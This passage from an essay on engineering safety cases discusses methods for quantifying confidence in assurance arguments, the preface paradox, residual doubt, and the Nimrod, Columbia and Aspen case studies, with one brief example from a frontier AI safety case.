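The 0.475 for version 2 came from knowing nothing about either instrument, but thousands of service records could have produced the same number. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object that a number does not show how it was reached, and that this information is lost as the numbers move up through an argument. They would call a claim true or false only if the evidence points consistently in one direction, has a clear interpretation, and comes from a trusted source and a sound method. Otherwise the claim is "uncertain", unless the team can control it well enough to treat it as an assumption. C fails the first condition as long as the log and the bench tests disagree.

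Dempster-Shafer theory still uses numbers but can also represent ignorance. Suppose a noisy sensor reads the color of a traffic light. We can assign some weight to "red", some to "red or yellow", and some to "red, yellow or green", which amounts to "don't know". The belief in a statement is the total weight assigned to it and to more specific statements. Its plausibility is the total weight assigned to statements that don't rule it out.

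Dempster's rule combines beliefs from two independent sources. For every pair of answers, one from each source, it multiplies the two amounts of belief and assigns the product to whatever the answers have in common. Some pairs, such as "red" and "green", have nothing in common. The rule discards the products for these pairs, whose total is *K*, and divides the rest by *1 − K* so that they add up to one again.

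The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found an example where the rule goes badly wrong. Two doctors examine a patient, and the first gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the second gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, so the rule multiplies their values for it, 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and discards the other 0.9999. It then divides 0.0001 by itself, which gives complete belief in a tumour, although both doctors considered one very unlikely.

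| Diagnosis | First doctor | Second doctor | Combined | Combined, if each doctor is 0.01 unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Brain tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.015 |

Defenders of the rule can reply that the inputs were at fault. Each doctor gave zero belief to the other's favourite diagnosis, and if both are right about what they rule out, only the tumour is left. In the last column, each doctor moves 0.01 from the favourite diagnosis to "don't know". The combined belief is then split evenly between meningitis and concussion, as most people would expect, with 0.005 left undecided.

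That is a good reason never to enter a zero, but such a large effect from a change of 0.01 is worrying. The rule also discards *K*, the best measure of how much the sources disagree. A safety team that uses the rule should report *K* next to the result and investigate if *K* is large. Researchers have proposed many other combination rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled the details satisfactorily.

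### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Most proposals for calculating confidence include an example in which the answer looks sensible. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016; journal version 2017) changed these examples to see whether the answers stayed plausible. Of the twelve techniques they found, five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or its relatives, and one uses a weighted average. They kept the original weights and rules wherever they could, so that implausible results could not be blamed on their own settings. Nine of the twelve techniques gave implausible results. Of the other three, two had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and the third had one that was not suited to variation.

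Graydon and Holloway criticized several techniques, including a Dempster-Shafer technique by Anaheed Ayoub and co-workers. They extended its example to 21 hazards and then added unfavorable evidence.

| Version of the safety case | Calculated sufficiency of the top claim |
|---|---|
| Good evidence for all 21 hazards | 0.801 |
| The same, with a very bad operational history | 0.777 |
| Good evidence, except for one hazard | 0.765 |
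| The same, with 19 of the well-managed hazards described as one | 0.079 |

The second row matches the pump's situation, in which the tests look good but the service record does not. The result of the calculation barely changes, and the case is still acceptable by the technique's own standard. The last row has the same system and evidence as the row above it but lists the hazards differently, and that alone changes the case from acceptable to unacceptable.

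A Bayesian technique by Xingyu Zhao and co-workers has a different fault. Their example is an argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated hazards A and B. When Graydon and Holloway lowered the confidence that the hazard list was complete from 85% to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only from 89% to 86%. Nobody with so little confidence in the list could be that confident that the system was safe.

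Direct evidence that the techniques work was scarce. Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski had tested theirs on 31 master's students, who judged the strength of arguments on a verbal scale. When students judged the same argument twice, their answers differed by roughly 0.6 to 1 step on the scale, depending on the type of argument. The technique's results differed from the students' answers by about as much. Graydon and Holloway call these results encouraging, but point out that the experimenters had also used the students' answers to calibrate the technique. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. This is weak evidence because the experts had only seen a presentation.

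Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody has shown these uses of probability theories to be trustworthy enough for deciding whether a critical system should enter service, though they do not claim that the theories themselves are wrong. They would want to know whether different analysts get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

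### Subjective logic and explicit warrants

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) answers some of these criticisms. It uses subjective logic, a relative of Dempster-Shafer theory, in which an opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one. A conflict therefore remains visible as a mixture of belief and disbelief, while ignorance is recorded separately as uncertainty.

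An analyst first decides how each group of lower claims supports the claim above. If all of them have to be true, she combines them with a version of "and". If any one is enough, she uses "or". If they are separate pieces of evidence for the same claim, she uses an operation called fusion. Under "and", disbelief in the whole is at least as great as disbelief in any part, so one badly managed hazard keeps disbelief in the whole high even if 20 others are well managed.

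She then gives each argument step two opinions, one about the higher claim if the lower claims hold and one about the higher claim if they don't. These make explicit what Toulmin called the warrant. In the paper's example, the first opinion is 0.95 belief and 0.05 uncertainty for every step. Even when the analyst fully believes all the evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, partly because the steps are not certain. With more realistic evidence, the top claim has 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

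The method still depends on sensible inputs. Where there are data, the paper suggests counting *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable instances and setting

*belief = r / (r + s + 2)*

Entering the pump's 10,000 passes and one overdose into the formula would give a belief in C of 0.9997. That might be a reasonable opinion about a pump's next dose, but a single real overdose refutes C. The formula misleads an analyst who doesn't notice that C is the wrong kind of claim for it.

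The paper works through a single small argument and does not test the method on Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. It acknowledges that "and", "or" and the main form of fusion assume independent evidence, an assumption that often fails in practice, for example when several measurements come from the same dataset. Analysts also have to supply more opinions as an argument grows. Practitioners have been slow to adopt quantitative methods, mainly because of the extra effort and the lack of guidance. Some also doubt that a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number", according to a 2025 study by Simon Diemert and co-workers that Bloomfield and Rushby cite.

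### Should anyone weigh an argument step?

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby weigh the evidence but use logic to judge the reasoning steps built on it. They consider evidential methods such as Dempster-Shafer theory plausible for the evidence but a poor representation of those steps.

Such methods can miss how lower claims combine to support a higher one. Suppose a higher claim rests on two lower claims, with confidence 0.95 and 0.90. If they concern two parts of the pump that both have to work, and the parts fail independently, confidence in the higher claim is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If they are two independent ways of showing the same thing, such as testing and static analysis, the doubts multiply instead, giving 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 and leaving confidence at 0.995. The numbers and the diagram are the same in both cases, so someone has to read the claims to know which calculation applies.

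Those who quantify the whole argument can accept this and reply that the 2026 method requires the analyst to do that reading before she chooses between "and", "or" and fusion. They can add that a deductive step is only as certain as the people who judged it. If a reviewer is 95% sure that the listed modes of operation are the only ones, writing "true" hides the remaining 5% of doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby still prefer deductive steps, but they have moved some way towards this position. Their 2025 method lets an assessor multiply by a factor for confidence in the inference. In their example, confidences of 0.8 in the lower claim, 0.9 in the side-claim and 0.95 in the inference multiply to give 0.684 for the higher claim.

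The remaining dispute is whether the numbers may be used before the conflicts are settled. Bloomfield and Rushby settle every defeater first, then check the logic before calculating anything. This order is their main answer to Graydon and Holloway. They admit that their formulas are not very sensitive to one bad claim among many. If 19 equally important hazards have confidence 0.95 and a twentieth has 0.05, their formula for separate hazards gives 0.905. But assessors would not have accepted the twentieth claim, so the calculation would not have begun. For an incomplete hazard list, their formula gives a sensible answer even without this safeguard, because it multiplies by confidence in the list. The result for Zhao's example would drop to about 0.1%.

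The safeguard works, but it means that they never use numbers to weigh an open conflict. They give C no number while report F is unsettled, although a team may attach one to a doubt it has accepted as residual. This keeps the hospital from being falsely reassured by the 0.78, but it also withholds the 0.49, which could have led the hospital to stop using the pump while the manufacturer was still looking for the syringe.

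## Whether a large safety case can be free of conflict

Assurance 2.0 postpones every calculation until a team has closed its case, meaning that no active defeaters or unsupported claims remain. A team can plausibly do this for a small case. In a case with hundreds of claims, a builder who has answered every objection may still expect some claim to be false, because her earlier cases turned out to contain false claims. If this expectation is reasonable, she can close the case without believing that all its claims are true.

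### The preface paradox

People who write academic books are in the same position. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) quotes the mathematician R. L. Wilder, who thanked his colleagues for their criticism and added that the errors in his book were not their fault. Such admissions are often sincere. An author whose readers have found mistakes in her previous books has good evidence that the new one contains some.

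But she also believes each statement in the new book, or she would have removed it. Call the statements *s₁* to *sₙ*. Her preface adds one more:

*not (s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ)*

She has good grounds for each of these *n* + 1 statements, but she knows that they cannot all be true.

Makinson tentatively answers that each of her beliefs is rational but the whole set is not, so she must change something to have a rational set. He calls this implication "remarkable and perhaps unwelcome", and he does not say which belief should go. The builder of a safety case has no obvious belief to give up. She would be ignoring her own record if she stopped believing that the case contains a mistake. Giving up one of the claims instead would leave the argument incomplete, and she has no reason to pick that claim over the others.

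### One hundred claims at 99%

Suppose the safety case for the pump rests on 100 claims, and its builder is 99% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so she should think that at least one is probably false.

Rushby gives this figure together with a more pessimistic one, which he takes from Ernest Adams's work on probability logic. Let *dᵢ* be the doubt about claim *i*, meaning one minus the confidence in it. Then

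*P(at least one claim is false) ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ*

The sum counts a situation twice if two claims are false in it, so it can be too high but never too low. This sum-of-doubts bound holds whether or not the claims are independent. For the pump, the doubts add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the bound does not rule out that the builder is certain to be wrong somewhere.

Claims can each be very likely even when they cannot all be true. If engineers know that exactly one of a machine's 100 parts is faulty, but not which, then "this part is sound" is 99% likely for each part, yet one of the 100 claims must be false. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, because the same holds for "this ticket will lose". At the other extreme, all 100 claims might depend on one test rig, so that they are either all true or all false, depending on whether the rig works.

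| How the doubts are related | Chance that all 100 claims are true |
|---|---|
| All the claims fail together or not at all | 0.99 |
| The claims are independent | 0.37 |
| Exactly one claim is false | 0 |

The builder therefore needs to know what her claims have in common as well as how many there are. A 63% chance of a mistake is also well below the 99% confidence she requires of each claim. If the claims were independent, she would need 459 of them to be 99% sure that at least one was false.

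Even a short argument can have this problem if confidence is low. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* considers the claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. That claim depends on three lower ones: that monitoring detects new kinds of cyber attack within a day (48% confidence), that the developer then revises the safety case within five days (81%), and that it takes the system offline within one further day (56%). The doubts add up to 1.15, so the bound again guarantees no confidence in the main claim. Multiplying the confidences gives 22%, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider exact here because each estimate already assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

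By December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either calculation for general use. Both give results that shrink towards the top of an argument, largely regardless of its shape. When claims cover separate hazards, they now take a weighted average, which is 0.99 for 100 hazards at 0.99 each. That is a sensible estimate of the chance that the pump will cope with the next hazard it meets. But if the pumps will meet all 100 hazards during their service life, all 100 claims have to be true, and the chance of that is still 0.37 if the claims are independent.

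### What the builder can consistently accept

One way to avoid the conflict is to give up, as the philosopher Henry Kyburg did, the rule that a person who accepts P and accepts Q may also accept "P and Q". The builder could then accept each claim without having to accept that they are all true. But a deductive step in a safety case relies on this rule to join its lower claims, so without it she cannot reach the top claim.

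Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, partly restores the rule in a "lossy" form. For a safety case, the sum of the doubts gives an upper limit on the loss. If a team can tolerate a total doubt of 10% over 100 claims, it can allow 0.1% for each, which means 99.9% confidence in each claim instead of 99%. A total of about 10% is a realistic target. Bloomfield and Rushby need more than 90% confidence that a system has no critical faults before they can usefully predict its long-run safety from the case and a period of failure-free operation.

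Another reply is to keep the rule but deny that the builder accepts any claim outright. She has 99% confidence in each claim and 63% confidence that at least one is false, which is consistent. This seems right as a description of what a careful person believes. But the certification authority has to approve the pump or refuse it, and Assurance 2.0 treats a claim as settled once its evidence passes a threshold.

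Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach "natural language deductivism", a name the philosopher Trudy Govier introduced as a criticism. It applies deductive logic to premises that are "reasonable or plausible" rather than certain, and they regard the conclusions as plausible in the same way. The preface paradox is a direct objection. A hundred premises can each be plausible while their conjunction is implausible, and a conclusion deduced from all of them may be no more plausible than the conjunction. To avoid this, a team would have to raise the threshold for evidence as the number of claims grows, which the method's three-valued rules do not require.

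The remaining reply is that inconsistent beliefs can be rational. Makinson came to accept this in 2012 and proposed criteria for when someone may reasonably keep an inconsistent set. The builder's set looks fairly harmless. If her 100 claims are logically unrelated, removing any one of her 101 statements leaves the other 100 consistent. But the pump's claim C, that it never exceeds the set dose, and report F, that one did, contradict each other on their own. An engineer who reads F knows which pump and sensor to examine, while one who learns only that some claim is probably false doesn't know where to start.

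### Conditions that nobody listed

An argument step can also fail when all its lower claims are true, because of a condition that nobody stated. Rushby traces this worry to the philosopher Carl Hempel, who raised it about scientific laws. For example, a metal bar changes length in proportion to its change in temperature, unless something rigid encases part of it, or somebody is hammering one end flat, and the list of exceptions is endless. Hempel called such conditions provisos. Philosophers disagree about whether they pose a real problem for science. Hempel's student Frederick Suppe thought Hempel was mistaken about them, and John Earman and co-workers rejected the problem outright.

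For the pump, the step from bench tests to safe use on a ward might require that the drug is no thicker than the test fluid, the tube has no kinks, and no other machine interferes with the motor. A reviewer can always think of another condition. Rushby grants that one could therefore argue that every step is inductive. But he thinks doing so would bring "philosophical purity but no actionable insight" and give up the firm commitment that he expects reviewers to attack.

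He is right that the label is useless if it appears on every step, but if a builder puts it on three steps out of 100, reviewers learn which three she trusts least. Assurance 2.0 leaves some room for this. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Their software lets a user mark an inductive step with a triangle, although the mark does not affect the assessment. They would rather the user attach a defeater to the step or add an unsupported claim that something is missing. Either one shows where the doubt is and blocks the claim above until somebody deals with it.

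The usual remedy is to add a claim that the list of conditions is complete, as a team does for its list of hazards. Rushby insists in *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases* that this "is not a trick."

Adding claims of completeness is legitimate, but it gives the builder more claims to be wrong about. If each of her 100 original claims needs a separate claim of completeness, and she is 99% confident in each of those as well, she now has 200 claims. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.13. The case is no weaker than before, because the doubt about missing conditions already existed and she had left it out of the count. But the proviso problem is now part of the preface problem, and making the argument deductive does not remove either.

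### Three classes of residual doubt

Assurance 2.0 lets a team accept some residual doubts, including doubts about events that nobody can rule out. For example, engineers may design a system to tolerate two faults because experience suggests that no mission will produce more, but a third fault is still possible. Whether the team may accept this doubt depends on the risk, meaning the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity.

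Bloomfield and Rushby sort such doubts into three classes:

- **Significant:** a single doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern. The team must eliminate or reduce it and may not accept it as residual.
- **Minor:** a single doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it.
- **Negligible:** even many similar doubts together stay below the threshold. An automatic code checker's complaints about programming style might belong here.

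For now, experts set the threshold and choose the class by judgement.

The minor doubts need the most attention because they accumulate. When a code checker cannot prove that a piece of software is free of a certain error, it issues a warning, and a person decides whether the warning is a false alarm. People make mistakes, so each dismissed warning leaves a minor doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10 of these might be acceptable but not 100. In the worst case, every dismissed warning is a real bug. Even if each bug very rarely causes a failure, together they might cause failures far too often. The team would then need a better checker or a different kind of analysis.

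A finished case may therefore contain minor doubts only if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby listed doubts that meet this condition as a fourth class, "manageable". The condition is a practical response to the preface paradox because it requires the team to judge the doubts together after judging each one.

### A bound on the chance of a false claim

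To see how much the accepted doubts could matter, Bloomfield and Rushby derive a limit on the probability that a claim C is false:

*P(not-C) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)*

A deductiveness doubt is that a step lacks a condition, such as the absence of a third fault. An evidential doubt is that the evidence misleads, as when a reviewer dismisses a genuine warning. An interior doubt concerns a step that seems complete but whose justification is not quite convincing in this case. (A team that suspects the step is actually wrong has to investigate and may not accept the doubt.)

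The derivation assumes the worst at each stage:

1. Some step may fail to be deductive. Assume that C is false whenever this happens. *P(not-C)* is then at most the probability of such a step plus the probability that C is false even though every step is deductive.
2. The software checks that the steps fit together, so errors of that kind drop out.
3. If the steps are deductive and fit together, C can be false only if some evidence or some step is unsound. The evidential and interior doubts cover these two possibilities.

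If the three terms for the pump were 1%, 2% and 0.5%, the chance that C is false would be at most 3.5%. Each term is itself a sum of smaller doubts, so a hundred evidential doubts of 0.1% each could add as much as 10%.

The formula assumes that the team has identified every doubt, so an unlisted one adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous it is. Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge that their method oddly lets assessors gain confidence that a system has no faults by ignoring remaining doubts that might have exposed some. In 2025 they wrote that the team must therefore consider how likely it is to have misjudged each residual doubt and how bad the consequences could be, and show that the resulting risk is below the threshold.

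### Gaps and contradictions

People willing to reason while conflicts stand could argue that accepting residual doubts already amounts to doing so, since a team may approve a system despite objections it knows are unanswered. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they may accept some "gaps" in knowledge, "but not contradictions".

Unlike C and F, "the system tolerates two faults" and "a third fault may occur" can both be true, so a team that accepts both can go on using classical logic.

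But the method's rules do not enforce the difference. A team may accept even a sustained defeater as a residual doubt if it judges the flaw insignificant, and no rule makes an exception for defeaters that contradict the claim. Suppose the hospital confirms F but finds that the overdose was a tenth of a millilitre of salt water. If the manufacturer accepts F as a minor doubt, its finished case values C, the claim that the pump never exceeds the set dose, as true, but also contains a confirmed report that it did. This is a labelled contradiction, much like the ones that software teams leave in their specifications. The manufacturer should instead weaken C, for instance to "the pump never exceeds the set dose by more than half a millilitre", so that F no longer contradicts it. Assurance 2.0 would fit its authors' description better if it required teams to weaken a claim whenever they accept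 a defeater that contradicts it.

The builder's belief that at least one of her claims is false is harder to classify. She could record it as a residual doubt, since Bloomfield and Rushby allow residual doubts that a team cannot locate more precisely. But the belief contradicts her 100 claims taken together, rather than being a gap in the case, and weakening any particular claim would not remove the contradiction. Once she accepts the doubt, the calculation counts it as false, and the software evaluates the case as if she thought it contained no mistakes.

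To justify accepting it, she has to argue that a mistake would probably do little harm, and she may be able to. Bloomfield and Rushby ask why modern aircraft are so safe when calculations like these give such low confidence in them. Part of their answer is that control software reads its sensors many times a second and soon corrects a brief error, while duplicate units outvote a faulty one. She could make a similar argument if an independent device cut off the pump when the flow was too high.

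A team can therefore close a safety case in the sense of dealing with every conflict it can find, but the builder of a large case cannot believe that all its claims are true together. Those who tolerate conflict describe her beliefs more accurately on this point. This does not help the manufacturer keep C while F stands, because the hospital has already shown the manufacturer which claim to check.

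## What accidents and studies show about unresolved conflicts

A team that leaves a conflict open may return to it later or forget it. If a team must close every conflict, it may investigate each one or find wording that lets it move on. We can't deduce which of these happens, so the evidence has to come from accident inquiries and a few small studies.

### Open hazards in the Nimrod safety case

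On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, finished refuelling in the air over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew had a fire warning. They could not reach the fire, and about six minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

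BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot-air duct, was in both groups.

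At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. Many of them had only a vague recommendation for "further work". The project team did not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. BAE Systems later accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its internal procedures, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

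The project team then had to decide what to do about the outstanding risks. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The team nevertheless rated H73 "Tolerable", on grounds he called inadequate and unrealistic. BAE Systems had concealed that H73 was open, and the project team closed it with the wrong answer, so both of the failures people worry about with unresolved conflicts occurred.

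Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, an uninvestigated fire hazard would have left the top claim unsupported. The software would have displayed this, so it would have been hard to describe the case as complete. But the project team could still have accepted H73 as a residual doubt. QinetiQ's representatives had not read the reports, and they would probably not have read the written justification for accepting it either.

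The accident is an equal problem for people who want to record conflicts and contain them. A disputed item was labelled "open", which is much like a pollution marker, but the people making the decision left that label out of their meetings.

Some of the worst conflicts were not labelled. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which guides those who now write safety cases for British military aircraft, compares the Nimrod safety case with the aircraft itself.

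| The safety case | The aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire started | That area had neither |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines | Crews used it routinely in flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducts had none |
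| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 |

In the last row, as in the pump example, service records contradict a reassuring claim. But in the pump example somebody has filed report F. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case did not consult the maintainers, who knew about the leaks, and operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that the original safety case existed. A defeasible logic, a four-valued logic and a theorem prover would all have missed these conflicts because nobody had entered the facts.

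Haddon-Cave thought the main cause was an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which turned the safety case into paperwork. People who already believe an aircraft is safe will probably do poor work with any method, so we can't learn from the accident which method is best. It does show that a claim that a safety case is complete is worth very little unless somebody independent has checked it.

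The Military Aviation Authority also summarises a 2008 article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that describes common traps. In one, a team claims in a diagram that it has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and cites the hazard log as evidence, although the log is much less tidy than the claim. In another, the "apologetic safety case", a team writes that something "doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because" of some other consideration. An accepted residual doubt has the same form. It may be reasonable, but a team with a finished design and a deadline has a strong motive to find a justification.

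### Foam strikes on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA had come to accept such strikes over more than 20 years, although its own design requirements ruled them out.

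Under the requirement, "no debris shall emanate from the critical zone" of the tank, apart from material that heating normally wears away. Designers relied on this, so the shuttle's heat protection only had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip dropped from a table. But on Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the shuttle so badly that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Photographs later showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had pictures.

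Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand near where the shuttle joined the tank. NASA usually classified such a loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly", so before the next launch somebody had to resolve the problem or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. The programme already had a rule much like the one Rushby wants.

| Flight | Foam lost from the ramp | NASA's response |
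|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | A piece 19 by 12 inches | Closed the anomaly after repairing the shuttle's tiles |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a hole up to 28 inches across | Blamed trapped gas, made vent holes in the foam and closed the anomaly |
| STS-50, June 1992 | A piece about 26 by 10 inches | One office accepted the risk, and another said there was no safety issue |
| STS-52, October 1992, and STS-62, March 1994 | Smaller pieces | None, because nobody noticed until after the accident |
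| STS-112, October 2002 | A piece 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Declared no anomaly and asked for a study |

NASA's 1983 response repaired the damage but did nothing about the foam. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, NASA marked a defeater as "addressed" without changing anything the defeater was about. The 1990 response did give a cause and a remedy, but the cause was a hypothesis that NASA was still studying 13 years later, and the Board's experiments suggested that other mechanisms might be at work.

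In 1992 two NASA offices closed the same foam-loss problem for incompatible reasons. One called it an "accepted risk", which NASA defined as a threat that engineers understood, could not completely eliminate and considered unlikely to happen again. The other called it "no safety-of-flight issue", meaning that it did not threaten the crew or the vehicle. Neither description fitted the foam, which kept coming off. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*, published by Spaceflight Now, reports that NASA did not fully understand why. A rule that two closures of the same problem must agree would have exposed the contradiction with little effort, but the same inconsistency reappeared ten years later.

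After STS-112, NASA's photography specialists recommended declaring another anomaly. Managers declined, and told the office responsible for the tank to find the cause and propose a correction by 5 December 2002, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after Columbia's planned return, so NASA had two missions scheduled to fly before anyone had to explain the foam loss.

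This conflict had an owner and a deadline, which is more than many conflict logs require, but missing the deadline had no consequence. If managers had declared the problem an anomaly, the next shuttle could not have flown until somebody resolved it or showed that it was harmless. They avoided this requirement by giving the problem a different name, then formally accepted the argument that it was safe to fly with foam losses. The Board thought this decision made it easier for managers to reason the same way when they heard about the strike on Columbia.

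Experience had also made people more confident than it should have. The Board observed that engineers and managers seemed to worry less about foam with each successful landing. But before Columbia's last launch they knew of only four losses from the bipod ramp. Suppose that each such loss had a one-in-four chance of destroying a shuttle. Four harmless losses in a row would still happen with probability

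*0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32*

Surviving four times was therefore weak evidence that large pieces were harmless, and the thousands of small dents in the tiles were mainly evidence about small pieces. People who think conflicts should lower confidence can fairly say that a calculation like this would have reduced the optimism. But someone would still have had to separate the large pieces from the small ones before counting.

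The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also criticised the Shuttle safety staff whose job was to challenge such decisions, writing that they frequently "accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support".

Columbia is indirect evidence about safety cases, since the conflict was between a design requirement and flight records, and NASA made the decisions in readiness reviews and hazard reports. Inquiries also examine only the tolerated conflicts that end in disaster. NASA presumably tolerated many other departures from requirements that never hurt anyone, so we can't tell from this accident how dangerous it usually is to leave a conflict open. It is more useful for showing how people can stop noticing a conflict without anybody lying about it.

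In a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) listed 12 parallels between the organisational causes of the Nimrod and Columbia accidents. They include "success-engendered optimism" and the "normalisation of deviance", in which people get used to breaking a rule because nothing bad has happened yet. NASA had helped his inquiry and he knew the Columbia findings, so the two investigations did not reach these ideas independently. He also recommended that the military rename safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name might discourage people from assuming from the start that a system is safe, but it would not have ensured that H73 was closed properly.

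### Deferred problems in nuclear safety cases

Regulators see many safety cases that never lead to an accident. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, lists common problems with safety cases in its guide for inspectors. Some cases leave problems that the operator should have solved to a "forward action plan" with uncertain timescales. Others make an unsupported assumption early on, such as that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and treat it as a fact in later chapters. The second problem is perhaps more worrying because readers of the later chapters can't tell that anything is unresolved.

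ONR says that problems of this kind can indicate a "good news culture", in which authors play down difficulties or argue them away. It sees the same tendency in the judgements of experts, who usually support the claim and seldom conclude that the plant needs improving. The guide gives no figures for how often these problems occur, so it can't show whether forgotten conflicts outnumber managed ones. But it draws on the regulator's experience of many cases, so it is harder to dismiss as an account of one bad project.

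ONR can accept a safety case that still has unresolved issues. It says a good case lists them, with a timescale for resolving each one. Nuclear practice therefore already allows something like dated containment, though ONR also reports that people misuse it.

### The Aspen project

Accident reports cannot show what happens when people deliberately argue over a safety case while a system is in use. A Japanese project called Aspen tried this with an online service that set programming exercises for students. Kuramitsu (2016), in *Continuously revised assurance cases with stakeholders’ cross-validation*, describes the project, which had no regulator. Four parties from different institutions reviewed one another's claims:

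- **The owner**, Kuramitsu, set the goals and coordinated the project.
- **The developer** was a programmer at a software firm.
- **The operator** was a system engineer with more than ten years' experience of running web services.
- **The user** was an instructor who taught with Aspen.

None of the other participants had used assurance cases before, and they had a lecture of about an hour on GSN. The software recorded who wrote each claim, piece of evidence and rebuttal. Anybody could object to a claim, and the parties met to settle disagreements. If nobody objected, the claim counted as approved by everyone, and all of them would share responsibility if it turned out to be wrong. Over 40 revisions, the case grew from four elements to 134.

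The operator raised nine objections to the developer's claims before the service opened. One was that the developer had claimed Aspen would keep its data intact without allowing for disk failure. There was no time to change the storage, so the weakness remained and the operator agreed to take responsibility for handling disk faults while running the service.

The service still failed several times, once during a class. The operator first suspected a bug in Aspen, and the developer did find some that looked relevant. But when they reviewed the assurance case, they noticed the operator's claim that "the servers can scale out", meaning the service could add capacity as demand grew. The operator had never tested this with real traffic, and nobody had objected. The servers could not cope with 40 students connecting at once.

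They later found a second mistake at the top of the case. The parties had assumed that 100 students would submit their work from home and estimated that no more than five would be connected at once. A class of 40 was well within the expected number of students, but its pattern of use was far from what the parties had assumed.

Kuramitsu attributes the failures to how the service was run, not to the developed software. The claims people had argued about therefore seem to have held up better than the claim everyone had accepted. This fits the difference in scrutiny, since the development claims went through ten revisions and the operation claims only two. The instructor and the owner did not know enough about servers to challenge an experienced operator.

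Dung's rules and Assurance 2.0 both accept a step by default if nobody challenges it, though assessors using Assurance 2.0 would at least have had to accept the evidence for the operator's claim. Neither method shows whether people stayed silent because they agreed or because they didn't know enough to object. The penalty for staying silent was meant to solve this problem. Kuramitsu reports that it did make people look for faults, but it could not give them expertise.

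The assurance case was more useful after the failure than before it. Kuramitsu thinks the team would have tried to fix the wrong thing without the case. The parties also used it to justify moving to a standard cloud platform and an existing open-source teaching system in the second year. But they found collecting evidence hard and expensive, and neither the developer nor the operator wanted to spend extra resources on it.

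Aspen is one small project, and a failed lesson is much less serious than a plane crash. Kuramitsu designed the method, owned the service, coordinated the parties and reported the results. No other team ran the same service without the arguments, so we can't tell how many failures the arguments prevented.

### How much reviewers find

In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and co-workers looked for logical fallacies in real safety arguments, and their reviewers found different errors. Whether a case has known defeaters therefore depends partly on who reviewed it.

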